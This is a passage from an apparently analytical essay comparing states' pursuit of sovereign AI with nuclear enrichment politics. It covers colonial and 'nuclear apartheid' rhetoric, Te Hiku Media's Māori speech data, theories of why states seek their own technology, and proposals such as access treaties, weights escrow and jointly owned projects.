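The comparison to colonialism reached the politics of a rich country in June 2026. After the order against Anthropic, Jean-Luc Mélenchon said that his party "refuses to let France become a digital colony of the US", according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, did not use this language, but he also moved to reduce reliance on American companies. He announced that civil servants would get a tool built on Mistral's technology, and that the French firm ChapsVision would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir said its contract there was still fully in force.

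### India and "nuclear apartheid"

Critics of the NPT had made a similar charge long before, calling the treaty's division between five states with nuclear weapons and everyone else "nuclear apartheid". In February 1998, three months before India's nuclear tests, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* applied the phrase to American sanctions on Pakistan.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made the charge most fully in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), which defended India's nuclear tests a few months after they took place. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified because it had tested one in 1964, two years after it attacked India on their Himalayan border. India did not test until 1974. Singh thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 made the arsenals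 of the five recognised states permanently legitimate.

He then applied the nuclear powers' own reasoning to India, asking why its weapons should be dangerous if theirs kept them safe. Many other countries, such as Japan and South Korea, were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and in his view only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He wanted either disarmament by everyone or "equal and legitimate security for all". India had never signed the treaty, so its tests did not violate it.

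Singh's argument about consistency is hard to answer, but it supports disarmament at least as well as it supports an Indian bomb. Many critics thought India simply wanted weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential, and to a public thirst for international recognition. A writer in the South Asian magazine Himal denied that the campaign against nuclear apartheid had anything to do with the decision to test. He argued that India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier, and that its own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

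Singh's essay partly confirms this reading. He presented India's weapons as self-defence against China and Pakistan, and described its nuclear status as a fact that other countries had no power to grant. Someone can sincerely object to discrimination and also want what the privileged have, so the critics' evidence weakens his account of India's motives more than his criticism of the treaty.

The comparison with apartheid is also weak because Black South Africans could not opt out of racial rule, whereas India could refuse to sign the NPT, and did. South Africa's first democratic government, which knew apartheid firsthand, helped negotiate the 1995 extension of the treaty that Singh condemned.

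Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" at the United Nations in 2005 about enrichment, which the NPT does not forbid. India's grievance over the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and all others faded after 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule on full safeguards. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. The exemption left the treaty's division in place but gave India many of the benefits of a recognized nuclear-weapon state.

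### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

States usually make these complaints on behalf of their people. The Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, make them against both foreign companies and their own government. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of the country, belongs collectively to five tribes. It has broadcast in the Māori language, te reo Māori, since the early 1990s and has recorded many native speakers.

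Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) recounts how the station came to build AI. Its staff began transcribing recordings for a language project in 2017 but found the work very slow. The next year, with money from a government fund, they started teaching computers to recognise Māori speech, and they later produced the first synthetic Māori voice. A public competition brought in more recordings. The New Zealand magazine The Spinoff reported in June 2025 that the models relied on about 1,000 hours of speech, all contributed with consent, and transcribed Māori with 92 per cent accuracy.

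In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model. According to The Japan Times (2023), OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2 per cent of the total, but it was more than Te Hiku's own models relied on. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), written on behalf of Te Hiku's language project, is the best-known response. Willison (2023) quotes its main questions: where the recordings came from, who gave OpenAI access to them, and who gave it the right to build something from them and release the result to everyone.

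Te Hiku and Kwet differ on the last question. Kwet treats free software as protection against foreign control, much as dependent states treat open-weight models. Te Hiku thinks that opening everything can lead to digital colonisation, because large companies have the staff and computers to exploit what is open and many Indigenous people do not. It calls itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Outsiders who want to use its speech software must sign a legally binding agreement. Banned uses include surveillance, mining Māori data and building new collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

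These restrictions apply to the New Zealand state as well as to OpenAI. Kukutai notes that governments suppressed the language for decades, that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and that its Privacy Act protects no collective rights. The Waitangi Tribunal (2025), which examines alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and the Māori, considered claims that recent policies discouraged the language in the public service. One policy removed Māori from government department names or put it second. A national model trained on Te Hiku's archive and controlled by ministers could therefore raise the same objections as Whisper.

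Te Hiku still depends on the state for some of its funding. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that a ministry is paying for its main AI project over seven years, and New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026) reports that the 2026 budget set aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting. The station also trained its speech models on Nvidia chips. The state could stop the funding and a supplier could refuse new chips, but neither would get the recordings by doing so. Other Māori organisations want more independence. In 2026 the tribal leaders' data organisation launched a storage network with seven sites, which *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes as entirely separate from government systems.

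Māori opinion is divided too. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in technology ethics, set out principles for sovereign Māori AI that include owning the servers, code and models, because "if we don't own it, we don't control it". Yet in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru describes computer recognition of the language as colonisation even when Māori people do it, and recalls that many elders avoided having their voices recorded. Te Hiku has its own elders' support, but no organisation or government can speak for every Māori speaker.

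### What the colonial comparison adds

Whisper is a good test of whether dependence can wrong people even when supply is secure and cheap. It is free, and its weights are public, so neither OpenAI nor the US government can take it away from anyone who has a copy. Te Hiku still objected, because OpenAI had used its people's speech without asking them. Free Basics was also free to its users, but its opponents objected that a foreign company would choose which part of the internet poor people saw.

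The objection to Free Basics is another complaint about subjection, which Pettit's account of domination explains without mentioning colonies. The objection to Whisper concerns how OpenAI got its materials, which the usual complaints about access don't cover, and it has a more modest remedy than national ownership. Iceland agreed to give OpenAI Icelandic data in return for access, so nobody could say that OpenAI had simply taken it. Better pay would answer the Kenyan workers' complaint, which would remain if Kenya built a national model with workers who were paid just as badly.

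Comparing data with land exaggerates the loss, however. A farmer loses a field when a coloniser takes it, but Te Hiku still has every recording it had before Whisper. It has lost some control over who uses the language and for what. This can still be serious for a small language, because a bad but popular tool can spread errors, and the company that sells it may keep all the profit.

Rich states fit the comparison only in part. France depends on American clouds and operating systems much as South Africa does, so it meets Kwet's test of who controls the infrastructure. But it does not supply American companies with cheap labour, and it has the money and engineers to build alternatives. *Dépendances numériques* (Theatrum Belli, 2026) reports that a French parliamentary inquiry described the country as "vassalisée" in July 2026. That word fits better, because a vassal keeps his own land and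 government but owes service to a more powerful lord. France also still governs New Caledonia, which the United Nations lists as a non-self-governing territory. A French national model would not by itself give the territory's Indigenous Kanak people any control over how developers use their languages.

Governments sometimes present their AI programmes as decolonisation. In *The myth of AI independence*, Snow argues that buying the buildings and chips from American firms contradicts this claim. She compares the contracts to colonial-era schemes under which European companies built and ran a colony's infrastructure in the name of development. The comparison fits a cloud service that the supplier can switch off better than it fits chips a state has bought.

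Domestic ownership may also not benefit ordinary people. In 2020, little more than a year after Ambani's speech on data colonisation, Facebook paid $5.7 billion for about a tenth of his digital company, and Google bought a smaller stake. Kwet described this kind of arrangement when he wrote that the big companies form partnerships with "corporate and state elites in the South". He reported that Microsoft had offered to collect data on South African pupils from school into adulthood so that the government could study the link between education and employment. Moving those records to a South African company would not have protected the pupils from their own government. Kwet therefore favours free software and popular movements over national champions.

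A national programme can still do better on consent than the companies it replaces. The Swiss developers of Apertus left out websites whose owners had opted out of data collection, even if they opted out after their pages had been collected. This is weaker protection than Te Hiku's, which requires people to agree before anyone uses their voices.

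## Why states want their own technology

Governments that call dependence colonial may have other reasons for wanting their own technology, such as fear of a rival, pressure from domestic industry or a wish for prestige. Their reasons affect what would satisfy them. A government that fears being cut off might accept a better guarantee of access, but one that wants recognition as a technological power probably would not.

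Political scientists have studied why states want their own technology most closely in the case of nuclear weapons. Their explanations need adapting, because a state can want enrichment or a language model without wanting a bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had enrichment or reprocessing facilities, but only ten have ever acquired nuclear weapons.

### Threats, domestic politics and prestige

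The usual explanation is that a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat and cannot rely on an ally to deter it. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) thought this explanation inadequate and added two others. In his domestic politics model, scientists, military officers or politicians who would gain from a weapons programme persuade the government to pay for it, and use foreign threats to justify it. In his norms model, leaders want the bomb because they think modern or powerful states have one, much as some poor countries set up national airlines that make little commercial sense.

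India is Sagan's main evidence that domestic politics can lead a state to build a bomb. India did not test one until ten years after China did, although American intelligence thought it could have done so by the late 1960s. In between, India's leaders and scientists argued over whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a few advisers and scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their plans. Her popularity rose from a low by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that this does not prove her motive, and her crackdown on a railway strike may also have won her support.

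France is his example of a state that wanted the bomb for prestige. The French government started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which French politicians often gave as the reason for the bomb. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced much the same Soviet threat as France but did not build a bomb.

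Sagan accepts that security best explains the largest number of weapons programmes. In *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, Farago (2025) goes further, arguing from several historical cases that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. That is plausible for a state with a hostile neighbour, but it doesn't explain why India waited ten years.

The security model predicts that demand for domestic enrichment or AI will rise after a supply cut-off and fall once a state has a supplier it trusts. If domestic politics is the cause, programmes should appear where a ministry, laboratory or company benefits from them, and continue after the danger has passed. If prestige is the cause, governments should copy one another and prefer visible projects. Sovereign AI projects have spread to dozens of governments since 2023, which may reflect imitation, but may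 also reflect how much more useful AI became over the same period.

### National identity and statehood

Another political scientist, Jacques Hymans (2006), argues in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* that a leader's nuclear choices depend on how he or she sees the nation in relation to the foreign country or group that matters most to it. A leader who sees the two as simply opposed feels fear, and one who thinks the nation is naturally the other's equal feels pride. Hymans expects leaders who feel both to seek the bomb, and he calls this combination oppositional nationalism.

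Hymans also predicts that leaders with pride but no such fear, whom he calls sportsmanlike nationalists, will not want the bomb but will still want to develop nuclear technology at home. He expects them to resent the NPT for dividing states into haves and have-nots. Pride makes people want to do for themselves what they believe they can do, so accepting help may feel worse than the harm it prevents. This fits Argentina well, since it paid more for worse equipment to avoid Canada's conditions. A cheap and reliable guarantee would not satisfy such a leader. Hymans adds that ordinary political calculation may explain choices about technology better than it explains the decision to build a bomb.

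Hymans tested the theory through field research on France and India, which built the bomb, and Argentina and Australia, which did not. All four had the technical capacity, a stronger rival in their region and an influential nuclear bureaucracy, so the usual explanations would have predicted that all of them would build the bomb. Four countries are a small sample, however. Researchers also have to infer a leader's view of the nation largely from what the leader said, which is hard to do impartially when they already know what the leader decided.

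Itty Abraham, a scholar of India's nuclear history, objects in *The Ambivalence of Nuclear Histories* to treating every nuclear programme as a step towards a bomb. Many had other purposes, and the programmes that governments called national relied on international collaboration. In his work on India, he describes atomic energy as a sign of statehood that let a newly independent government show it was modern. Priya Chacko connects this to colonial rule. Indian nationalists widely believed that their country had fallen to the British because it lacked modern science and technology, so nuclear technology had a special significance for them. Building a reactor was better proof that India had overcome this lack than buying one ready-made.

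Abraham's point about collaboration applies to AI too. Most sovereign AI projects have foreign partners, but governments still present them as national.

### Profit and control of networks

Few newcomers would enrich uranium if their only aim were to save money. South Korea is an exception because its reactors could use a whole plant's output. The economic case is stronger if the government values what its engineers learn as well as what the plant produces. Argentina's enrichment plant never became a commercial success, but its builder, INVAP, later exported research reactors. Governments may hope for similar benefits from AI. South Korea guarantees customers for its developers by setting a quota for Korean models in its free public AI services.

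The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a state might worry about dependence even when its supplier is friendly. In a 2019 article they argued that global networks, such as those for payments and data, tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and officials able to use that authority, can collect information from everyone who uses the hub (the panopticon effect) or shut a target out (the chokepoint effect). In 2012, for example, American and European pressure led SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments, to disconnect Iranian banks. The order against Anthropic was another use of a chokepoint, and the CLOUD Act gives American authorities a panopticon.

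Tran cites Farrell and Newman to explain why the distribution of AI dependencies matters. Their theory predicts that demand for a national technology will grow before any supplier cuts off access, and that it will be strongest where suppliers are few. Enrichment only partly fits this prediction, because most countries with reactors buy from its very few suppliers without complaint. Political relations with the supplier's government seem to matter at least as much. In AI, the theory implies that governments would start with chips, the hardest part to replace, but many buy Nvidia's, and most of them probably had no realistic alternative.

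### Statistical studies of nuclear programmes

Statistical studies look for conditions that accompany weapons programmes across many countries. For *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Singh and Way built a data set that separates exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They used hazard models to estimate how conditions such as a long-running rivalry change a country's chance of taking the next step in a given year.

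A review of later research, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, links demand for weapons to enduring rivalries and military disputes, and supply to transfers of sensitive technology. These results favour the security model, although disputes are much easier to count than prestige or bureaucratic pressure. The studies disagree about whether the NPT reduces proliferation. One difficulty is that governments with no interest in weapons join most readily, so membership may reflect restraint that already existed.

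PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested its models by using them to "predict" past years and comparing the results with Singh and Way's categories. Models that included social factors did better than models with technical factors alone. The researchers had to use many years of data because few countries were at any stage of proliferation in a single year, and they acknowledged that their models were not perfectly calibrated.

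In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear help, while states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. His finding supports developing countries' complaint that they have received too little in return for their NPT promises. However, Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes seldom lead to bombs, because they make a secret weapons project easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions.

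So few states have built the bomb that classifying one country differently can change a study's result. Hymans dates India's definitive decision to 1998, while Sagan's account centres on the test of 1974. More importantly, these studies mainly try to explain why states seek weapons, so a state that wants enrichment only for fuel may not appear in their data. Sovereign AI has no comparable body of research. The CNAS index records how many projects governments support and what they cost, but not why governments chose them.

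### The cases compared

The explanations differ in what they predict about supply cuts, guarantees, cost and symbols. The table applies these tests to ten cases.

| Case | Did demand rise after a cut? | Did it survive a guarantee? | Did the state ignore cost? | Symbol or useful capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, enrichment | Yes, but it was already seeking partners | None offered | Unclear | Useful: a commercial plant, decades later |
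| Argentina, enrichment | Yes, but it had already planned a full fuel cycle | None offered | Largely | Mixed: announced success at 0.781 per cent |
| Iran, enrichment | Yes, notably in 2010 | Yes, in 2005 and 2006 | Yes | Mixed: made research-reactor fuel, then accepted a tiny plant in 2015 |
| Saudi Arabia, enrichment | No cut | Not tested | Yes, to keep the option | Unclear: no power reactor yet |
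| Emirates, enrichment | No cut | No: renounced it for co-operation | No | Useful: four working reactors |
| India, AI | Began before the June 2026 cut | None offered | No: spent little | Mixed: idle chips, but models for Indian languages |
| France, AI | Yes, but it began earlier | None offered | No: largely private money | Mixed: widely used models, far behind the best |
| South Korea, AI | Yes, but it began earlier | None offered | Partly | Useful: judges rewarded use as well as test scores |
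| Switzerland, AI | Began before the cut | None offered | No | Useful: open code, confidential translation |
| Emirates, AI | No cut | Accepted American control | Largely | Mixed: vast campus, run mostly by American companies |

Supply cut-offs seem to accelerate states' demand for their own technology more than create it. Brazil, Argentina, Iran, France and South Korea all did more to develop their own after losing a supply, but each had already started or planned its programme. The timing does not show which other motives drove them, because a cut-off can frighten a government, embarrass it and help its domestic industry all at once.

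States' responses to guarantees are weak evidence of why they want their own technology. Of these states, only Iran clearly turned down a fuel guarantee, and it distrusted the governments that offered it. Hymans would attribute the refusal to pride, but a government worried only about security might also have refused. Nobody has yet offered a dependent state a comparable guarantee for AI.

A government may ignore cost for the sake of security, prestige or a domestic lobby, so low spending is more informative than high spending. India's AI Mission has spent so little of its budget that the government may want sovereign AI less than its speeches suggest.

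Secrecy also gives a clue to states' motives. Brazil, Argentina and Iran all hid enrichment work for years, and a secret plant brings no prestige. Prestige may explain why Argentina and Brazil announced their first success so proudly, but it doesn't explain the earlier secrecy well. A wish to avoid suppliers' conditions explains it better, as does a wish for a weapons option.

The cases also leave out most states. Nearly all involve a state that wanted its own technology, while dozens of others buy fuel and AI without objecting. A factor used to explain Iran's demand may be just as present in a state that is content to buy. Rivalry, for instance, cannot be a sufficient explanation, since the Emirates feared Iran and still renounced enrichment.

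### Stated reasons and sellers' interests

Officials' public explanations are weak evidence of their motives. Sagan points out that leaders have an interest in saying that their choices served the nation. Historians who trust these explanations tend to look for a threat that arose around the time of the decision, and they usually find one. In 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, attributed his country's nuclear weapons to Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who had arrived in Angola in 1975. But South African scientists had begun research on nuclear explosives in 1971, apparently for use in mining, and their first device was too large for an aircraft to drop.

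*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with two officials' statements about whether their countries needed nuclear weapons. Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984 said that building a bomb would be stupid because Brazil faced no threats. He may have meant it, but his navy took part in a secret nuclear programme for which the air force dug test shafts. In 1974 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that Pakistan would not divert vast resources to a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional weapons. Pakistan had started its bomb project two years earlier, so his words make more sense as a request for arms.

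A state can also come up with its reasons after it has decided. Jaswant Singh's essay on nuclear apartheid appeared months after India's 1998 tests. According to an account published by Smith College, Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee had told his staff within weeks of taking office that "there was no need for much thought". Private records written before a decision are more reliable than public explanations given afterwards. For Brazil, the secret record of President Geisel's 1978 meeting is better evidence than any speech.

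No such records are public for sovereign AI, and recent studies mostly take the motives for granted. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) assume that nations want it for economic advantage and national power, though they acknowledge this is debatable. They compare AI to combat aircraft, since a country that buys fighters but cannot build them always relies on a foreign partner. Their proposed measure of sovereignty counts only computing power and frontier models. By that measure, the Apertus model adds almost nothing to Switzerland's sovereignty, so the measure cannot explain why the Swiss wanted it.

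Tran's review of research on how governments justify their programmes cites a study by Daniel Mügge, which found that the EU's case for AI sovereignty generally gave more weight to competitiveness and independence from other jurisdictions than to citizens' control. Other researchers argue that national AI strategies help to create the future they describe by directing money and attention towards it. A strategy may therefore be better evidence of what a government wants others to believe than of why it acted.

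Companies that sell sovereign AI also promote demand for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence. That August, Nvidia told investors it expected sovereign AI to bring in more than $10 billion that financial year. National developers have a similar interest. Pratyush Kumar, who warned Indians not to confuse access with ownership, runs Sarvam AI, which trains its models on subsidised chips.

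The June order did cut off Indian users, so their interest does not make the warnings false. But the situation resembles Sagan's domestic politics model, in which the people who want a programme also supply the reasons for it. Their interest may also influence what governments buy. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not anyone uses it, so it has less reason than Sarvam to care that most of the AI Mission's chips are idle.

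## Whether guaranteed access to AI could satisfy these states

No state that produces AI has yet guaranteed others access to it the way six governments offered to guarantee Iran's supply of nuclear fuel. Researchers and diplomats have proposed such arrangements since 2023, usually calling them AI benefit-sharing, meaning that the leading AI states share the gains with others. The proposals differ in what the recipient would hold and how easily someone else could take it back.

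### What the proposals would hand over

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit sharing into three kinds, according to what is shared: the resources used to make AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. If the donor changes its mind, the recipient's position depends heavily on which of these the donor shared.

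| What the donor shares | What the recipient holds | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised use of a model over the internet | An account | The developer or its government, within hours |
| Time on a cloud company's chips | Credit on someone else's machines | The company, its government or the donor, within hours |
| Chips | The machines | Nobody at once, but the maker can withhold updates and replacements |
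| Published weights | A permanent copy | Nobody, but the developer can keep its next model closed |
| Training for engineers | Skills | Nobody, but the engineers may emigrate |
| A share of AI profits | Money already paid | Whoever pays can stop the next payment |

Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in cloud computing because a donor can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed, but this control is a dependent state's main objection to it. They warn elsewhere that a country could come to rely on a foreign model and then be threatened with losing it unless it adopted certain policies. They also doubt that donors would be generous. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

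In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a bargain loosely based on the NPT. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. Recipients could choose from subsidised access, help in adapting models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and models. The United States and its allies would form the core of the group because they control the supply of chips.

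O'Keefe saw that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep its chips and model weights. He therefore wanted benefits that would be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". These aims conflict, because a mechanism that stops a departing member from running a model could also be used against a member that stays.

Other proposals would have states build or buy AI together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool members' money, develop AI systems or acquire them from companies, and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based project that would share the benefits of its research with members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a project led by the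 United States with its allies and private companies, and would use access to advanced chips as the incentive to join. A member of such a project would in effect hold a licence to a model the project owned. The project could suspend the licence, and the state hosting the project's computers could seize the model.

The access commitments that governments have made are much weaker. The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began with the dangers of advanced AI and had by then turned to spreading its use (Carnegie Endowment, *Safety to Impact*, 2026). Its declaration was endorsed by 89 countries and the EU (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026), including the United States and China (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In it, they recognise "the importance of enhancing the affordability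 of and access to AI resources" (quoted in Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026).

The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI as the means of providing access. The Charter is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and the signatories have only "taken note of" it, News On AIR (2026) reported. The declaration therefore gives recipients no right to access. Four months after endorsing the declaration, the United States cut off foreign users of Fable 5 without breaking any promise it had made in Delhi.

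Suppliers and recipients also want different things from these schemes. In an article summarised in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, two officials of India's AI Mission argued that developing countries need computing power and data to move from being "AI takers" to "AI makers". CNAS (2025), however, advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", much as nuclear suppliers hoped that fuel banks would reduce demand for enrichment. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer money or monitored access to its best models in return for international agreements. Critics in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* expect benefit-sharing on its present course to reinforce the power of the leading states.

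### Treaties with notice periods

Several arrangements could make access harder to revoke. The simplest is a treaty in which the producer state publishes the grounds on which it may restrict a model, consults the other government before acting, and keeps the service running through a notice period. A producer state that broke these terms would have to accept arbitration or pay compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies, along with notice clauses in commercial contracts. A contract alone would not be enough, because Anthropic could not have honoured one on 12 June without defying the order.

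Emergencies are the main difficulty with a treaty guaranteeing access. Governments would insist on an exception that let them stop a dangerous model at once. That exception would not have prevented the June order, because Washington regarded Fable 5 as dangerous. A narrower exception could let a government withdraw a dangerous model from foreign users at once only if it also withdrew the model from its own citizens. According to Christakis, American officials had no ready legal means of withdrawing a model at home, so Congress would have to create one.

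A treaty should also last longer than a policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

A notice period would ease the fear of a cut-off by giving customers time to switch. A treaty could also answer the complaint about subjection if the dependent state had helped to write it and a court or arbitrator could enforce it. Pettit does not regard a constraint of that kind as domination. However, guaranteed access would not give the state the skills to build its own models.

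### Weights in escrow

Escrow would put a copy of the model beyond the supplier's sole control. The developer would encrypt the weights, deposit them and the software that runs them with a neutral custodian, and divide the key among several holders. In a three-of-five scheme, the key is s in the formula y = s + ax + bx², where a and b are random, and each of five holders receives a different point on the curve. Any three holders can combine their points to work out the curve and therefore s, but two points are consistent with every possible value of s. Real schemes do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. The holders would release the key only after an agreed event, such as a withdrawal that breached the treaty.

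A developer's bankruptcy could also interrupt access. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers commercially fragile because they are investing far more than they earn. A treaty between governments would not keep a failed company's servers running.

Depositing the weights abroad would probably require an export licence in advance. The developer would also have to make a new deposit for each model, and could stop doing so before cutting off access. Even with the weights, the recipient would need chips, 64 or more for a model the size of Kimi K3, and could not assemble them quickly if the supplier also controlled their export.

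Releasing the weights would be hardest in a case like that of June 2026, because the key holders would have to decide whether to hand over a model that the producer state had just declared unsafe. The IAEA's director general makes a comparable decision about the fuel bank, but the bank releases only low-enriched uranium, whereas releasing the weights would hand over all of the model's capabilities. Escrow is therefore more plausible for ordinary models than for the ones governments fear. For ordinary models, it would answer the complaint about a cut-off and weaken the supplier's power over the recipient, but the recipient could learn from the copy only after its release.

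### Copies in the recipient's territory

If a copy of the model is already running in the recipient's country, the recipient doesn't have to wait for a release, but the copy's value depends on who can shut it down. OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi run on local chips under an American company's control. Cohere, by contrast, cannot access the models its customers run.

A compromise is technically possible because some chips can keep a model encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor. The recipient could run the model without being able to copy it, for as long as the developer kept renewing a digital licence. If each licence lasted ninety days and the developer could not cancel it early, the recipient would have a notice period without needing a court to enforce it. A supplier that wanted to be able to stop a dangerous model immediately would refuse such terms.

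Suppliers may also want chips that report how a recipient uses them. Dennis and colleagues note that such monitoring would limit a country's freedom to use shared computing for its own goals, which defeats the purpose if the country wanted self-determination. If a recipient may retrain its copy of a model, its engineers would learn how to adapt a model, but much less about how to make one.

### Shared ownership with votes

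In a jointly owned project, the voting rules matter more to a small member than the size of its stake. Urenco's unanimity rule lets each of its three governments block the others, whereas Iran, with a tenth of Eurodif, could not make France deliver enriched uranium. An AI project could make supply the default and require a large majority to suspend a member, so that no single producer state could cut a member off. But the project would soon stall if every routine decision also needed a large majority.

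The host state could still override the votes, so Ukraine's share of the Angarsk centre was of little use after 2022. This problem is easier to solve for AI than for enrichment, because a second centrifuge plant costs nearly as much as the first, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. The members could keep identical copies in several countries, although each additional copy would give thieves another target.

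Joint ownership is the only one of these arrangements that could fully answer the complaint about learning, because members' engineers could help train the model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* favours recruiting from many countries but accepts that fear of misuse may require security checks and limits on who can be hired. The states with the least experience of AI would probably have the fewest staff on the project. A bigger obstacle is that no producer state has offered to put its best models into such a project. Dependent states could start one without them, as the EU has done with its shared supercomputers, but their model would start well behind the producers' best.

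### Galileo and the credibility of guarantees

Satellite navigation offers evidence of how far governments trust a friendly supplier's assurances. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS). It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the possibility of denial was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

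Europe's decision is the most informative because most of its governments were American allies and GPS was free. In 2002, after the GPS signal had improved, they released about €450 million to develop Galileo, and in 2007 and 2008 they agreed to spend about €3.4 billion from the EU budget on building it. It began service in 2016. In 1994 Washington had told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it expected to give at least six years' warning before ending the civilian GPS service, but this did not rule out a temporary denial in a crisis. An AI treaty with a broad emergency exception would have the same gap.

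Europe built Galileo partly out of distrust, but also to bring contracts and skills to its space industry, so the project answered the complaint about learning as well. Canada and Australia, which are equally close to the United States, kept relying on GPS. Galileo is therefore good evidence that some allies with enough money will not settle for an assurance, but weak evidence that most states would reject one.

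Woodward and Rogoyski think guarantees will be even harder to believe in AI, because the technology belongs to private companies with duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But building a rival system, as Europe did with satellite navigation, is also harder in AI. A navigation system is expensive to build but then needs only upkeep and replacement satellites. By an estimate they cite, the cost of training a leading AI model has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, matching the leaders would cost nearly fourteen times as much after three years. A government might therefore distrust an American guarantee of access to AI but have no better choice than to accept it.

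### Assured access with a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski base their strategy on that conclusion. "States do not need to own the frontier to secure their critical systems," they write. In their view, a state needs assured access to good models, a fallback for when access fails, and staff who can judge and run whatever it obtains. It also needs enough diplomatic weight, ideally pooled with other states, to influence the terms of access. Enough domestic computing to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

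Their example is Britain, where the government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model. But Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Because Britain can buy a fallback but not continued access to American models, they consider its remaining exposure chiefly diplomatic.

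They want dependent states to bargain with assets such as the Netherlands' lithography machines and Taiwan's chip factories, and to insist on enforceable guarantees in any large purchase of American technology. A guarantee is more credible if the supplier would lose something by breaking it. They reject the view that the June order was an aberration, arguing that governments tend to reuse a measure once it has worked. They add that even if export controls on AI fail as the controls on encryption did, a state could be locked out for months or years first.

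The fallback is weakest in cyber defence, where they most want protection. They describe an older model as "a floor, not parity" against attackers with better ones. Their strategy would keep hospitals and ministries working through a cut-off but leave them easier to attack.

### The case for possession

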